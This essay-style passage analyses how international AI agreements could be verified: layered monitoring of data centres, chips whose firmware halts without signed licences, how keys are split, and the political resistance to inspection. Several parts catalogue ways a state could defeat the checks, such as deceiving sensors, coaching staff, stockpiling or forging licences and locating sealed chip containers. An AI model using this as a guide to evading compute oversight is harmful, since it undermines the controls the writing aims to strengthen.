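If a country refused or expelled inspectors, AI Frontiers expects the other country to force it to slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. These measures might well work, but they are no substitute for verification, because the attacker would have no inspectors to tell it whether the sabotage had succeeded, and the victim could retaliate in the same way.

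### Several kinds of monitoring at once

New START lost its inspections, its commission and its data exchanges within a few years, leaving only national technical means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, intended to ensure that losing one does not end verification. Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself once fully developed.

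| Layer | What it does | How a party could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Use older chips without the features |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Refuse installation or cut the connection |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did | Disconnect or deceive the sensors |
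| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Threaten staff, or keep the secret to a few |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Coach the staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy without consent | Hide the activity |

Harack and colleagues support such combinations with a simple calculation. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one method and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, and the two are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 per cent.

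It is reasonable to assume that verification methods fail independently when a cheat is trying to fool the instruments, but much less so when a government expels all the verifiers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the government ends both methods with one political decision, the chance of escaping both is about 11 per cent, and adding a third method that needs the government's consent barely lowers it. Of the six layers, only national intelligence would clearly survive a complete break in cooperation, though whistleblowers might still get word out at great risk to themselves.

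Layers help more against partial obstruction, which is also more common. If an operator disconnects the power meters and blames a technical fault, the network taps still work, and the inspectors can ask for a rerun. In a rerun, the operator declares every job its chips have done, and the inspectors repeat a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the declarations are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

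Harack and colleagues warn that a party might swamp the verification system with numerous or very complicated declarations, and suggest that the agreement limit their number and complexity. They also suggest an idea they call highly speculative, in which a state would seal its military AI chips in shipping containers that it could put wherever it liked, while sensors inside reported to the other side. The state would have to bring in any container that lost contact for more than a set number of seconds for reinspection. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the state was hiding. A state could still ignore the recall or deny the violation, but the other parties would know about the lost contact or the refusal.

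The personnel layers could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to circumvent the chips and devices until research has made substantial progress. Less of that research has been done than the number of proposals suggests. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, found that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype.

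A few pilots are under way. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a system for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with taps on the network. A startup called Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers with monitoring devices for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the right way to test equipment that a hostile owner will have in its own building, but the pilots cover far fewer racks than a data centre contains.

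### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A chip with an expiring licence stops running when its owner refuses an inspection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how firmware could do this. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip and sets how many clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work, it may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret code only it has, and the chip checks the signature. The chip then counts its cycles and halts when it has used up the allowance. Each licence has a unique number so that an owner cannot reuse it.

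*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers a milder version in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity. The licences can arrive by any route, even on a hand-carried storage device, so they would work in a military data centre with no internet connection.

If the regulator renewed licences only after a successful inspection, a state that delayed the inspectors' visas would soon lose its computing power. This would need no order, whereas the shutdown in MIRI's draft requires one that a Council member can veto.

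How much training an operator could do after turning inspectors away depends largely on how long its licences last. At the speed assumed for the warehouse, a licence for a week's work would let 10,000 H100s do 2.4 times the training that MIRI's draft allows, and a licence for a day's work would allow about a third of that limit. But *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends licences that last for days, so that an honest operator has time to restore a broken connection. Ideally, the firmware design would also let each chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but a cheat could then stockpile them before turning the inspectors away.

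Harack and colleagues describe three options for who holds the keys that sign chip licences. If the inspected state holds them and the others only monitor the licences it issues, it can leave the agreement with all its chips running. If the other side holds them, the state would lose a great deal by leaving, but a rival government could switch off its computers for its own reasons. The third option is to divide the keys among several holders and require a set number of them to sign each licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a chip would count the valid signatures before accepting an instruction.

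Suppose five parties, one of them the inspected state, hold keys for signing chip licenses, and three must sign. The state then needs two other signatures to keep its chips running, and stopping them takes three refusals. If all five must sign, any holder can stop the chips by refusing, and so can anyone who destroys a key. If the United States and China are the only holders, requiring one signature lets each license its own chips, and requiring both lets each shut off the other's chips. Adding a neutral third holder and requiring two signatures would solve this, but both countries would have to trust that holder with the deciding vote.

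The keys need protection from theft, which would let the thief issue unlimited licences, and from permanent loss, which would disable the chips for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* advises keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) estimates that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and run on existing chips. Intel already sells processors with features it can activate remotely. But the paper rates the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low, and a government with good engineers might forge licences or disable the counter.

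A stronger design seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that supervises it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that designing and testing one version could take under two years, while Al Ramiah and colleagues expected several years of research. The longer estimate looks more realistic given how few prototypes existed in August 2026. Features built into the chips themselves would take at least a few years to spread, because new chips have to replace old ones. A state could refuse to retire its old chips in the meantime.

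Harack and colleagues assume that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to the chips can defeat any control in the hardware. Inspectors or cameras would therefore have to guard the chips, and the owner could obstruct this monitoring in the familiar ways. However, the owner would have to defeat the control before its current licences ran out, so a short delay in monitoring would no longer be enough.

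The rules on the chips will need updating, for example when better algorithms make a lower FLOP limit necessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that operators could choose not to install a voluntary update. One answer is to make the rules expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses limited lifetimes for updates, longer lifetimes when the parties disagree, and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. An extension protects everyone from a sudden shutdown, but it also lets a party that prefers the old limit prolong it by continuing to disagree.

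### Daley's feedback loop

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks essay that described a joint US-Chinese secretariat, argues that better verification can provoke enough resistance to defeat it. Monitoring a data centre may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, or which sites do military work. The inspected state therefore restricts the data it hands over, which leaves the other state less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the other state cite that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. This requires more access, which gives the inspected state more reason to resist.

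Harack and colleagues point out that even simple sensor readings from the sealed containers can reveal sensitive information. A rival could set off a minor earthquake, note when each container's sensors registered the shock, and work out where the containers were. Blurring the sensor data would make this harder, but it would also make tampering harder to detect.

Daley illustrates the domestic politics with the nuclear test ban. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity, although this is difficult in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument, because somebody can always imagine a hidden training run that the monitors would miss.

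Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose what they want to protect. A test in August 2026 gives this some support. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see, while AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, a protected area of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

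The test shows that two willing parties can keep their secrets from each other during an evaluation. No state tried to break the enclave, and Google had offered the model. Daley accepts that researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks no one has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

AI Frontiers gives almost the opposite reply, that the secrets are hardly worth protecting because states can steal them anyway. Researchers change employers, companies discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or hack the network, so inspectors would add little to the leakage. This may well be true of AI companies in 2026, but it becomes less true as their security improves, which IFP wants the US government to encourage. The argument also doesn't address the concerns of a defence ministry whose programs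 run on the same chips.

Daley proposes making monitoring "filterable", meaning the inspected party could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants a jointly trusted panel to test claims about evasion using assumptions agreed beforehand, so that opponents cannot invent a new objection each time an agreement is close. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

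The argument is strongest against whole-lab inspection, which exposes nearly everything. It is weaker against licences, because the issuer may need to learn only whether an inspection took place. But under licensing a state gives up control of its own computers, and it may object to that even more.

### Whether states would join

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the harm transparency does to a state's security can outweigh the benefits of an arms control deal. A right to delay or refuse inspections limits that harm, so if drafters remove it, the important states may all decline to join, even if the system is otherwise excellent.

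Suppose, for illustration, that a verification system with vetoes would catch half of all serious violations and that the United States and China have a 60 per cent chance of accepting it. A system without vetoes would catch 90 per cent, but has only a 20 per cent chance of being accepted. After accounting for the chance of rejection, the system with vetoes would catch 30 per cent of serious violations on average, and the system without them 18 per cent. If the chance of accepting the system without vetoes rose to 40 per cent, its average would rise to 36 per cent, making it the better option. Nobody knows the real figures, and they could change quickly after a serious accident.

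Daley adds that a state with a large lead may not want monitoring on any terms, because if it expects the lead to last, early warning of each other's training runs mainly helps its rival. Better inspection design can do little to change this reluctance.

Harack and colleagues propose rules that start out lenient and tighten over time. Each state might at first exempt a few sites, and fewer every year. A state could also deposit a digitally sealed list of its facilities, which it could not alter, and open parts of it later or when challenged. This lets a state commit itself before it has to trust anyone, though a false entry could go unnoticed while it stayed sealed.

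Another proposal is for rivals to move computing capacity into neutral countries gradually and in equal steps, so that each year both would lose more by leaving the agreement. A state that dislikes the direction can still leave early and lose little. That is inconvenient, but better than discovering its reluctance once everyone depends on the system.

Verification could also begin with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing tools such as remote video inspections on chips that the United States sells abroad, partly as practice for a wider agreement. Buyers have a reason to accept the conditions because they want the chips. The method is less useful for China, the hardest case, because China makes some of its own AI chips.

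IFP's best argument for developing these tools is that the alternatives are worse. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement in 2026 would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. A state that wants to avoid both might accept a power meter and a network tap instead.

### When a false alarm stops the chips

A false alarm can do serious damage if it shuts a site down instead of only prompting an inspection. In the earlier example, ten innocent sites would have to stop work every month if the trigger also suspended a site's licences until the inspectors had finished. At the earlier estimate of $6.5 million a month for a site with 10,000 H100s, a week's shutdown would lose each owner about $1.5 million, or $15 million across ten such sites. A rival could also set off an alarm deliberately, for instance by hacking a power meter, to get a competitor's data centre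 shut down.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates detection from punishment. Its tools would flag suspected violations, and enforcement would begin only after investigators had confirmed one. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. Daley proposes graduated consequences, beginning with closer inspection or the suspension of market access. All three safeguards protect innocent owners, but they also reintroduce a decision that a guilty owner can delay.

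As a compromise, an alarm could automatically start an inspection and slow the site's chips to a tenth of their normal speed, while a full shutdown would need a vote. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach the limit in MIRI's draft instead of 2.9, so inspectors would have weeks to get in. An innocent owner would still lose most of its capacity in the meantime. Halving the speed would leave the owner more capacity but give inspectors less than six days.
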